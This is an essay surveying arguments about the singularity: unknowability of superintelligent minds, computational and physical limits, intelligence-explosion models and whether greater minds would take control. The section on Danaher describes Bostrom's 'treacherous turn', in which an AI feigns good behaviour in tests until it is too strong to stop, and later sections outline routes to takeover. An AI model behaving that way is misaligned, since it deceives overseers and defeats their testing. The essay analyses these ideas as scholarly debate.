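You should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from each machine. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, its random choice was probably a bad one, and you will win sooner than you expected. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you should worry, because it compared that move with every alternative, including the one you thought best, and rated it higher. Your forecast of the result therefore comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, not from adding up your forecasts of them. With unlimited time to work out every line of play, you would know both the moves and the result, and the two forecasts would always agree.

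This kind of prediction normally requires knowing the mind's aim. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions because they had built it to do so. If someone had secretly reprogrammed it to lose as fast as possible, an unaware spectator would have confidently predicted that it would win, and been wrong.

Arbital argues that people could still infer something about a mind whose aim they didn't know. Explorers who found a huge alien machine might recognise its metal pipes as a stable way to hold a shape and its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry energy, without knowing what the energy was for. Nearly every aim requires energy, so people can be surer of a mind's methods than of its goals. They might also infer a goal from the results the mind kept producing, but this is riskier because different goals can produce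 the same results for a long time. A machine that has earned money for its owner for three years may aim to enrich the owner, or may need the money for something else.

Chess also limits what a player can do. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but who knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world might have no such limit, or at least none that people could see.

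*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, illustrates this with an air conditioner. The machine heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Someone in 1517 who saw the design would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. But if they knew that the builder wanted a cool house and had always succeeded at such things before, they could have predicted that the house would be cool.

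A forecast based on aims also requires some idea of what is possible, which would be harder for that person to know. Alchemists in 1517 wanted to turn lead into gold, and someone who trusted their skill would have wrongly predicted that they would succeed.

### The objections of 1998

Bostrom raised a practical objection to the unknowability claim. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, then nobody can tell which present actions would make it better or worse, and people have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome. The claim could still be true, but nobody can consistently believe it and also recommend precautions. Vinge asked in the abstract of his 1993 paper whether people could guide events, and the question makes sense only if some consequences are foreseeable.

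Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent minds competed, he expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious idea was to predict the future from the superintelligence's values. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to match. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it is created and work out the ideal world for each. Bostrom compared these possible futures to tracks, because once history was on one, it would stay on it to the end.

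He pointed out that the creators might make a serious mistake and give the machine values they hadn't intended. Even someone who knew the machine's values might not be able to work out what they implied. The aim of "as much pleasure as possible" is clear enough, but nobody knows what arrangement of matter would achieve it.

The possibility of a mistake later became central to Bostrom's thinking. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" (quoted in Danaher, 2015, *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*). If so, people could not infer the machine's goals from its creators' values, which weakens his 1998 method. He relied instead on the kind of reasoning Arbital applies to the alien machine, and predicted that a superintelligence would probably gather resources without limit, whatever its goals.

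The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commenters, defined predicting the future as having grounds to give different possibilities different probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to give Clinton a very high probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that people couldn't make this kind of prediction about a world with dominant AI.

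If ten outcomes seem equally likely and you can rule out two, the probability of each of the others rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. That is enough to refute "completely unknowable", but it wouldn't help much in making plans. Nielsen granted that forecasts might become much less reliable, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economies.

Finney dismissed the comparison between people and insects for the same reason that Hanson dismissed the goldfish comparison, but he added that it is fairer to ask whether an insect's simple, built-in model of the world works on people. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well by living with people. Likewise, people might predict the few things that mattered to them about greater minds, without coming close to following those minds' thoughts.

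Finney's examples are all insects that have survived. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts covered large parts of the American West, and within about thirty years the species had vanished, probably because farmers ploughed up the valleys where it bred. The locusts' instinct to fly away from large animals did not protect them from ploughing. Insects also had a very long time to evolve their responses to large animals, while people would meet the first superintelligence with no such preparation. So a simple mind can predict parts of a complex one's behaviour, but those may not be the parts that the simple mind's survival depends on.

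Anders Sandberg had a different complaint, which Broderick and Hanson repeated in their comments. He said many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as some believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". Hanson added that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse that world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Hanson saw no wall across the future, only a fog of possibilities into which people see less and less clearly, as they always have. The complaint is about the claim's effect on discussion, so it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. But a fog fits Nielsen's point about probabilities better than a wall does.

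### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge once suggested, possibly through a character in his fiction, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. He later conceded that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

Vinge defended only the mild version of the unknowability claim, but his intuition still favoured the strong one. In the email discussion he wrote that his idea left entirely open what the world would be like after the singularity, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Yet he told Hanson that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Speculation could matter that much only if some guesses about superhumans were better than others, which the strong claim denies.

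### Limits on any mind

Some outcomes are impossible whoever is in charge, and people can rule them out without knowing anything about a greater mind's aims. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence, each of which supports some forecasts:

| Kind of limit | Example | A forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Information can't travel faster than light | A mind on Earth will wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars |
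| Real time | Nobody can simulate some processes precisely enough | It will have to wait for the results of some experiments |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | A new factory will take longer to build than to imagine |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | It will sometimes be wrong about the weather |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve in practice | It will have to settle for approximate answers to some of them |
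| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | It will have no general method for finding such faults in software |

Pinball is an example of a firm limit on prediction. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that a small error in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball bounces off a round disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. A mind that could measure the position a million times more finely could predict fewer than nine extra bounces. It could still win at pinball by using the flippers to correct the ball's course during play, which doesn't require knowing the whole path in advance.

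Nielsen pointed out that people can discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

Genewein and colleagues warn that these limits rarely settle the questions people most want answered. They don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and wildlife of pre-industrial times. The limits leave a vast range of things possible, including most of what people hope for or fear from superintelligence.

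### Theorems and conjectures

Complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require, gives limits that don't depend on our understanding of physics being right. But many of these limits are conjectures, and AI systems overturned one of the best-known conjectures in October 2026.

Nielsen's example in 1998 was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple switches, each of which turns one or two yes-or-no signals into another. If you have the circuit and its inputs, you can find the output by working through the switches in order. In the succinct version you get only a short description of the circuit, and a few hundred characters might describe one with 2^100 switches. A computer that worked through a billion billion switches a second would need about 40,000 years to get through them all.

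Shortcuts exist for some circuits, but mathematicians have proved that no ordinary program is fast in every case. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. The proof relies on a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time. A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would face the same limit.

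Nielsen was wrong to write that the proof also covered quantum computers. Most experts would have expected the limit to apply to them, but nobody had proved that when he wrote. A proved limit holds only for the machines and methods that the proof covers.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an unproved conjecture about 3-SAT, a logic problem with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Solving it means determining whether any set of choices meets every condition. In 2025 a careful forecaster might have said that even a superintelligence would need exponential time for the worst cases. Then an OpenAI model found a method that, according to Aaronson (2026), takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments lost their support.

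The practical forecast has changed much less than the theory. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent is smaller than n by a factor of √log n. That factor is less than 4 for a million choices and reaches 10 only at about 10^43 choices, so the worst cases of 3-SAT would still take far too long to solve. But the refutation removed the reason for thinking that nobody would find a much faster method.

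In November, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about complexity that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow a similar pattern, and with 30 rows each number is a sum of about 2.7 × 10^32 products. A shortcut gives the determinant of a table that size in tens of thousands of steps. The theorem means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications.

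So people can now predict with great confidence that no mind, however intelligent, will find one. The proof doesn't cover methods that manipulate the digits in other ways, or approximate answers, and people already have a reasonably fast way to approximate the permanent when the table contains no negative numbers. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that complexity limits often describe the worst case, while approximate methods may do well in practice.

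The most famous question in the field, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open in early December 2026. Most experts think the answer is no, but many of them also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A forecast about greater minds based on P ≠ NP could fail in the same way.

Physical limits are less certain than theorems but more certain than most conjectures. Nobody can prove that nothing travels faster than light, since a law of nature could turn out to be wrong. But a century of experiments supports the light-speed limit, and much of the rest of physics would have to change if it were wrong.

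### The price of saying that its reasons are beyond us

Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, compares some claims about superintelligence with a defence of belief in God. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire where nobody sees it. He argued that the suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about good and evil to draw this conclusion, because God may have reasons that people cannot understand.

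Danaher sees a similar argument in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Engineers might keep a new AI in a closed test environment and release it only after it has behaved well in thousands of trials. Bostrom warns that an AI with hostile aims might behave just as well as a friendly one until it was too strong to stop. Good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good intentions, just as sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering is poor evidence against God.

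This kind of scepticism is hard to confine to one question. Danaher cites Lovering, who argues that every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or would not do. Someone who says that God's reasons are beyond us can no longer make such claims with confidence. For AI, Danaher thinks Bostrom's treacherous turn could support either of two opposite conclusions. One is that the idea is absurd, because accepting it would mean suspecting that existing machines are already hiding their abilities. In that case, engineers should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right and people should be even more worried than he is, to the point of shutting down AI research.

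Bostrom has a better defence than the sceptical theist. He gives a reason anyone can follow for the machine to behave well, that deception would help it get out, rather than saying its reasons would be beyond us. The comparison is a more serious objection to Vinge's strong claim, though Danaher doesn't discuss it. If greater minds are unknowable, then no confident claim about what they will do is justified, including Vinge's own.

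The best known of these is his forecast that shortly after people create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". Nobody could know this if the world beyond that point is unknowable. The new minds might leave for another star, devote themselves to mathematics or insist that people stay in charge. Vinge suggested in 1998 that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. Nobody could know that the human era would end "shortly" either, since that assumes the new minds would act quickly.

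The strong claim justifies neither optimism nor the conclusion that a mind with unknown aims would probably destroy us. Knowing nothing about a mind's aims is no reason to think they were chosen at random. The argument that we would probably be destroyed, because people could survive in only a tiny fraction of possible worlds, treats all those worlds as equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems rely on the same kind of assumption to show that all learners perform equally well on average.

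Whether Vinge's sentence is defensible depends on what "the human era" means. If it means the time when people are the most intelligent beings on Earth, it ends by definition when a greater mind appears, and the sentence doesn't predict what that mind will do. If it means the time when people control events, the sentence is a forecast, and supporting it requires reasons to think that greater minds would want control, or would take it in pursuit of something else, and that people couldn't stop them. There may be good reasons to think so, but anyone who relies on them is claiming to know something about how such minds would behave.

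## What would follow from smarter-than-human minds

Vinge expected that once smarter-than-human minds existed, progress would speed up, those minds would build still smarter ones, and the human era would end. Each prediction needs its own premises. Smarter-than-human minds might speed up medicine for centuries without building anything smarter than themselves, or they might build far smarter successors while people went on running the world.

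### Faster progress

Vinge expected faster progress because greater minds would test possibilities faster than people can. This assumes that they would work on the problems that count as progress. Hanson thought in 1998 that even if they did, the argument showed much less than Vinge supposed. If better minds make some kinds of work cheaper, output jumps but may then keep growing at its old rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year and smarter minds suddenly raise its output by half. Twenty years later it is about 2.2 times its original size, compared with 1.5 times without the jump. If the growth rate had risen to 10 per cent instead, it would be 6.7 times as large. Hanson found little support in economics for a simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or processor speed. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and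 computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

Finney replied that computers might have done too little so far for the effect to show. He expected their total processing power to overtake that of all human brains within a few decades, and then perhaps to become thousands or millions of times greater. Hanson answered that even then world output might double about every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Output now takes more than twenty years to double. At Hanson's rate, it would grow 32-fold in a decade.

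Hanson had himself published a model with even faster growth, which Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In this model, firms turn computers into skilled workers by running emulations of human brains on them, and the world economy then doubles in a matter of months, though none of these workers is smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues describe a milder version of the same effect, estimating that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cheap copies of ordinary ability could therefore greatly speed up progress, so an acceleration would not show that smarter-than-human minds had arrived.

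Max More objected that a superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, laboratories and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". When the physicist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge replied that the new minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people who stayed behind. More's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when the machines would still have to buy land, electricity and equipment from people.

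Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a modern version of More's view. They call advanced AI transformative, but they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. If an AI designs a good drug in an afternoon, regulators must still approve it and hospitals must learn to use it. Two of them had argued a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, because it can transform society without being a separate species.

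They are probably right about hospitals, but an AI laboratory needs to persuade very few outsiders before it adopts a better training method. Slow institutions could delay changes in everyday life while research inside a few companies advanced quickly. Kapoor and his colleagues allow for this possibility, since they list the prospects for self-improving AI among the things people need evidence about.

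How much a bottleneck matters depends on its share of the work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can never become more than ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, the limit is a factor of two.

### Good's chain of machines

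Greater minds would face fewer of these delays if one of the things they improved was themselves. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore it can design better machines than people can (from 1 and 2).
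4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. Therefore it can design a machine better than itself (from 3 and 4).
6. The same is true of each new machine in turn.
7. Therefore machine intelligence will rise far beyond human intelligence (from 5 and 6).

The fifth step is sound as long as a better design exists and the machine has resources like those its makers had. The sixth is an extra premise, because Good's definition compares the machine with people, and people did not design the second machine. To produce an even better third machine, the second must be a good enough designer to overcome whatever has become harder in the meantime. The definition therefore supports one improvement but does not establish that more will follow.

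Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to supply what was missing. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument was short:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
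4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each line of his argument, to allow for a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He also set loose timescales, with centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his argument doesn't require dramatic change in any one year.

The move from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making minds that people can improve so that it produces smarter ones. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk he gave, noted that neither having children nor emulating brains qualifies. A perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original, and copying it doesn't show anyone how to make it cleverer. Training a neural network is a better candidate, because engineers can add data and computing power or change the learning method.

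The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers recognised that the thesis might fail. If a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would keep increasing, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

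Nobody has a unit for intelligence, so percentages of it are suspect. Chalmers avoided this problem because, as *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) explains, he needed only a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other abilities people care about. A capacity amplifies itself if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Skill at improving AI training methods might qualify, and engineers can measure it in hours or computing power saved.

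The argument assumes that skill at improving training methods correlates with other abilities. An explosion in that skill matters to the rest of us only if the resulting systems also get better at chemistry, strategy or persuasion. Otherwise the process could end with systems that are superb at engineering AI and useless for anything else.

### How much depends on one exponent

A simple equation shows how sensitive the conclusion is to the strength of the feedback:

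dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is the amount of the self-amplifying capacity, measured in some definite unit, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly the present amount affects further growth. With c = 1 and a starting value of 1, the results are:

| r | I at time 10 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | About 4.6 | Each gain makes the next one slower |
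| 0 | 11 | Steady |
| 0.5 | 36 | Faster and faster, but by a shrinking percentage |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | The same, with the percentage shrinking more slowly |
| 1 | About 22,000 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | Infinite, at time 10 exactly | Hyperbolic |
| 2 | Infinite, at time 1 | Hyperbolic |

When r is 0.5, the square root of I rises by half a unit in each unit of time. It goes from 1 to 6 by time 10, so I reaches 36. When r is 2, 1/I falls steadily from 1 to zero, so I reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. Each further tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before.

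The equation produces a mathematical singularity only when r is greater than 1. No machine would become infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point. An explosion that ended after a thousandfold gain would still be more than enough to produce AI++ if the gains carried over to other abilities.

The middle rows of the table are troubling because a forecaster who estimated r as 1, give or take 0.1, would have done well by the standards of economics but still couldn't say whether the result at time 10 was a thousand or infinity.

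Delays between rounds of improvement also affect how fast growth happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the total doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that emerged late, the same factor would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. The arithmetic applies to any process whose output drives its further growth, though Yudkowsky did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. A machine that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement has a much smaller c than one that can rewrite its own software overnight.

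### Whether improvement gets harder

Hanson expected weak feedback mainly because people make the easy improvements first. Teachers begin with the most valuable ideas, so schooling eventually adds less and less to what students can produce. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The rise was steady, but it would have accelerated if smarter people had greatly improved teaching. Computers made engineers far more capable, yet Moore's law continued at the same pace because chips became harder to design.

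Yudkowsky replies that none of these people could use their gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the basic way their brains work. A machine could do all three. This is a fair answer to the examples from schools and factories. It is less convincing about chips, where engineers used each generation to design the next and progress still did not accelerate.

Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that each substantial gain in thinking did not require exponentially more natural selection, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would rest on a handful of species, and we could not infer from it how hard improvement becomes above the human level.

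Chalmers suggested that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, but that it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design skill, not intelligence. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers could answer the second by making design skill the self-amplifying capacity, but he would still need evidence from later in the process.

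Thorstad has plenty of evidence that research gets harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and only huge increases in staff and money kept Moore's law going. The semiconductor evidence undermines a model of Bostrom's in which r equals 2 and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, because Bostrom supported the model by assuming that Moore's law took roughly constant effort.

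Falling productivity does not rule out an explosion. Chip power doubled between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years, and each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before to keep the same pace. If machines did all the research, and each doubling in the power of their chips also doubled the amount of research they did, effort would grow by 100 per cent each time instead of the 14 per cent needed. Each doubling would then take only 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would take less than five. Limits on factories and energy, and the size of atoms, would stop this long before then. But the same figures that Thorstad uses against the explosion are compatible with an r well above 1, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already allow for diminishing productivity.

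He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo ratings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. If a program gains 400 Elo points a decade, its rating grows linearly but that ratio grows exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to produce a measure that has grown exponentially. This ratio qualifies, but it would be foolish to conclude that chess programs have been undergoing such an explosion. Whether growth counts as explosive depends on the unit, so it is more useful to ask how much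 each gain helps produce the next.

Thorstad's best point is that such growth may not last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the record. It described past growth very well, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive and growth slowing.

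Rapid growth now is not evidence that growth will continue through several more thousandfold increases. But growth can go a long way before it levels off, and neither Hanson nor Thorstad gives a reason to think that AI would level off near the human level, which is just the level evolution happened to have reached when people began to build machines.

### What AI already adds to AI research

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the "effective compute" available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third, which amounts to a threefold gain. The product of these factors is 11.25, which they round down. Some estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms are sixfold instead of threefold, but they are based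 on different methods and periods, so they don't show that progress has doubled in speed.

These figures are a baseline for judging how much AI could speed up progress. If AI doubled the speed of research on algorithms, so that they improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow about 34 times a year. A tenfold gain would then take about eight months instead of a little over eleven. Overall progress would be much faster, but far from twice as fast, because neither hardware improvements nor spending growth would speed up. Spending also can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by more than 9,000. Starting from $100 billion, annual spending would reach several times world output.

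AI has also directly improved the tools used to make AI. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. Its developers, Novikov and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it had made an important piece of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster on average. This reduced the total training time by only 1 per cent, which illustrates the bottleneck problem. Gemini models had helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, as in the loop that Good described, but it would take about seventy improvements of that size to halve the training time.

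Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so the faster method that OpenAI published in October 2026 could bring larger gains if anyone makes it efficient for matrices of practical size. Genewein and colleagues also think AI systems are plausibly already producing better training data for their successors.

None of this determines the value of r. Estimating it would require following several rounds of improvement and checking whether AI help in each round made the next one come sooner, after subtracting the effects of extra money and staff. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when frictions will slow it down. They recommend tracking it closely, which would take little effort compared with what people might learn.

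### A claim that the chain is impossible

The logician Selmer Bringsjord thinks that no amount of measurement will help, because the chain of ever greater machines cannot exist. In an interview published by Mind Matters (2022), he called the singularity a mathematical impossibility. His argument relies on the fact that logicians can sort machines into classes by what they could compute with unlimited time. A turnstile, which remembers only whether someone has paid, is in a low class. Every ordinary computer belongs to a higher one, if we ignore limits on memory. Higher still are imaginary machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as Turing's problem of telling whether any given program will stop. The argument then goes roughly like this:

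1. A human-level AI would be an ordinary computer.
2. No machine can create a machine of a higher class.
3. A mind far above the human level would have to belong to a higher class.
4. Therefore human-level AI can't lead to a mind far above the human level.

The third premise is wrong. AlphaZero belongs to the same class as a weak commercial chess program, yet reliably beats it. Machines in the same class can differ enormously in speed, memory and method, and the arguments of Vinge, Good and Chalmers require only such differences. The second premise is also doubtful, because building something is different from simulating it. If physics allowed machines of a higher class, a robot with good instructions might assemble one without being able to calculate what that machine would do.

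Bringsjord's argument does work against a stronger idea that he discusses in the interview, that the gap between machine and human intelligence will be infinite. This may be a problem for Kurzweil's admirers, but Vinge had already said he was not claiming an infinite gap. Bringsjord (2011) also compared belief in the singularity to religious faith, and objected that a sharp toddler could hold a conversation far better than any computer. That was reasonable evidence in 2011, but it is no longer true.

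### From smarter to dominant

Vinge's most alarming consequence, the end of the human era, is a claim about who controls events. A mind could be smarter than everyone without controlling anything, so the argument needs several more steps:

1. Minds far more intelligent than people exist.
2. Such minds could take control of whatever people now control.
3. At least one of them will try.
4. Neither people nor other machines will stop it.
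5. Therefore people will lose control.

In 1998, Nielsen distinguished two kinds of superintelligent AI. A "dominant" AI seizes control of every area in which people think their own dominance is important, while a "limited" AI leaves at least some of those areas alone. He thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would be dominant, since very intelligent beings may lack the inclination or the ability to run other people's lives. As an example, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president.

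He also compared people with bacteria. Both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, because they mostly succeed in different ways and places. Superintelligent machines might likewise fill a niche that people hardly use, and so have little reason to compete with us. People and machines might even make use of each other, as people and the *Penicillium* mould that gives us penicillin have done.

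Vinge conceded much of this. He agreed that bacteria are not dominated, and that people and superhumans might share the same territory. People might not even recognise the superhumans as minds, and might take them for another force of nature. But he cautioned that if the greatest minds moved somewhere better, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck here with us.

The comparison with bacteria is less comforting than Nielsen made it sound. Bacteria have survived us because they are tiny, live almost everywhere and can double their numbers in under an hour. People are large, need farmland and fresh water, and take about twenty years to grow up. In those respects we are more like the big mammals that shared land with early human hunters, many of which are extinct. Unlike bacteria, people could also survive but lose any say in their own future, which most would consider a disaster.

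Feynman's lack of interest in politics is also of limited comfort, because a single superintelligence that did want control would be enough to cause concern. If 500 superintelligences each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of seeking control, the chance that at least one would do so is above 99 per cent. But one that sought control would face 499 others, some of which might side with people or object to the disruption.

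At this point, the case for an end to the human era depends on the intelligence explosion. A machine that improved a thousandfold in a few days might have no serious rivals, whereas if many machines improved together over decades, each would have competitors, and people would have time to notice problems and respond. Thorstad points out that anyone who drops the explosion from the argument must do more to show that machines could take control by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. He thinks nobody has yet shown this in enough detail.

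People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Companies that let machines make decisions might outcompete those that rely on managers, and armies might face the same pressure. Owners and governments would then hand over a little more control each year, for the same competitive reasons that led Vinge to argue in 1993 that nobody would halt the technology. This could happen even if no machine sought power and machine intelligence grew slowly.

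### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon find a flaw in the usual case for danger, which resembles Vinge's. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, state its two premises roughly as follows:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

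The usual argument is that these two premises together imply that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon reply that the premises use the word "intelligence" differently. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. The claim about losing control requires general intelligence, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A military commander with general intelligence can plan a campaign and also question whether to fight the war at all. Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligence with only instrumental intelligence would escape human control. If it could also question its goals, it might reject a monstrous one, which would make the orthogonality thesis false.

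The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the argument still holds, because instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that was good enough at reaching its goals, in a wide enough range of situations, would get around the people who stood in its way, and it would not have to reflect on whether those goals were good.

Häggström's position seems stronger. Being able to question a goal is also different from giving it up. A tobacco executive can understand the moral case against selling cigarettes and still keep selling them. Müller and Cannon would need the further claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind both sees what is good and comes to want it. Some philosophers believe this, but it is at least as controversial as anything in the argument they criticise.

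The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence could have a goal that is terrible for people or one that is excellent for them. Which is more likely depends on how people build such machines, and can't be worked out from the definition of intelligence.

Hanson doubted that intelligence was the real issue. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argued that their fears would apply to any descendants with greater powers and different values, whether machine or flesh, and whether stronger in mind or body. Older generations have always faced a mild form of this problem, and faster change makes it worse because each lifetime overlaps with stranger successors. One reply posted with the comment was that someone could also call a computer virus our "descendant" without having any reason to treat it as one. Another reader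 pointed out that human children rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. Hanson is right that greater power and different values produce the conflict, but machines could differ from us in both far more than any generation of children has differed from its parents.

### What the definition settles

How much follows from the existence of a smarter-than-human mind depends on how "smarter than human" is defined. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, faster progress follows almost at once on problems that thinking alone can solve, provided that someone sets the machine to work on them. By weaker standards, faster progress may not follow from a single machine. Under any definition, the machine's existence does not guarantee faster progress on problems that need experiments, factories or public consent.

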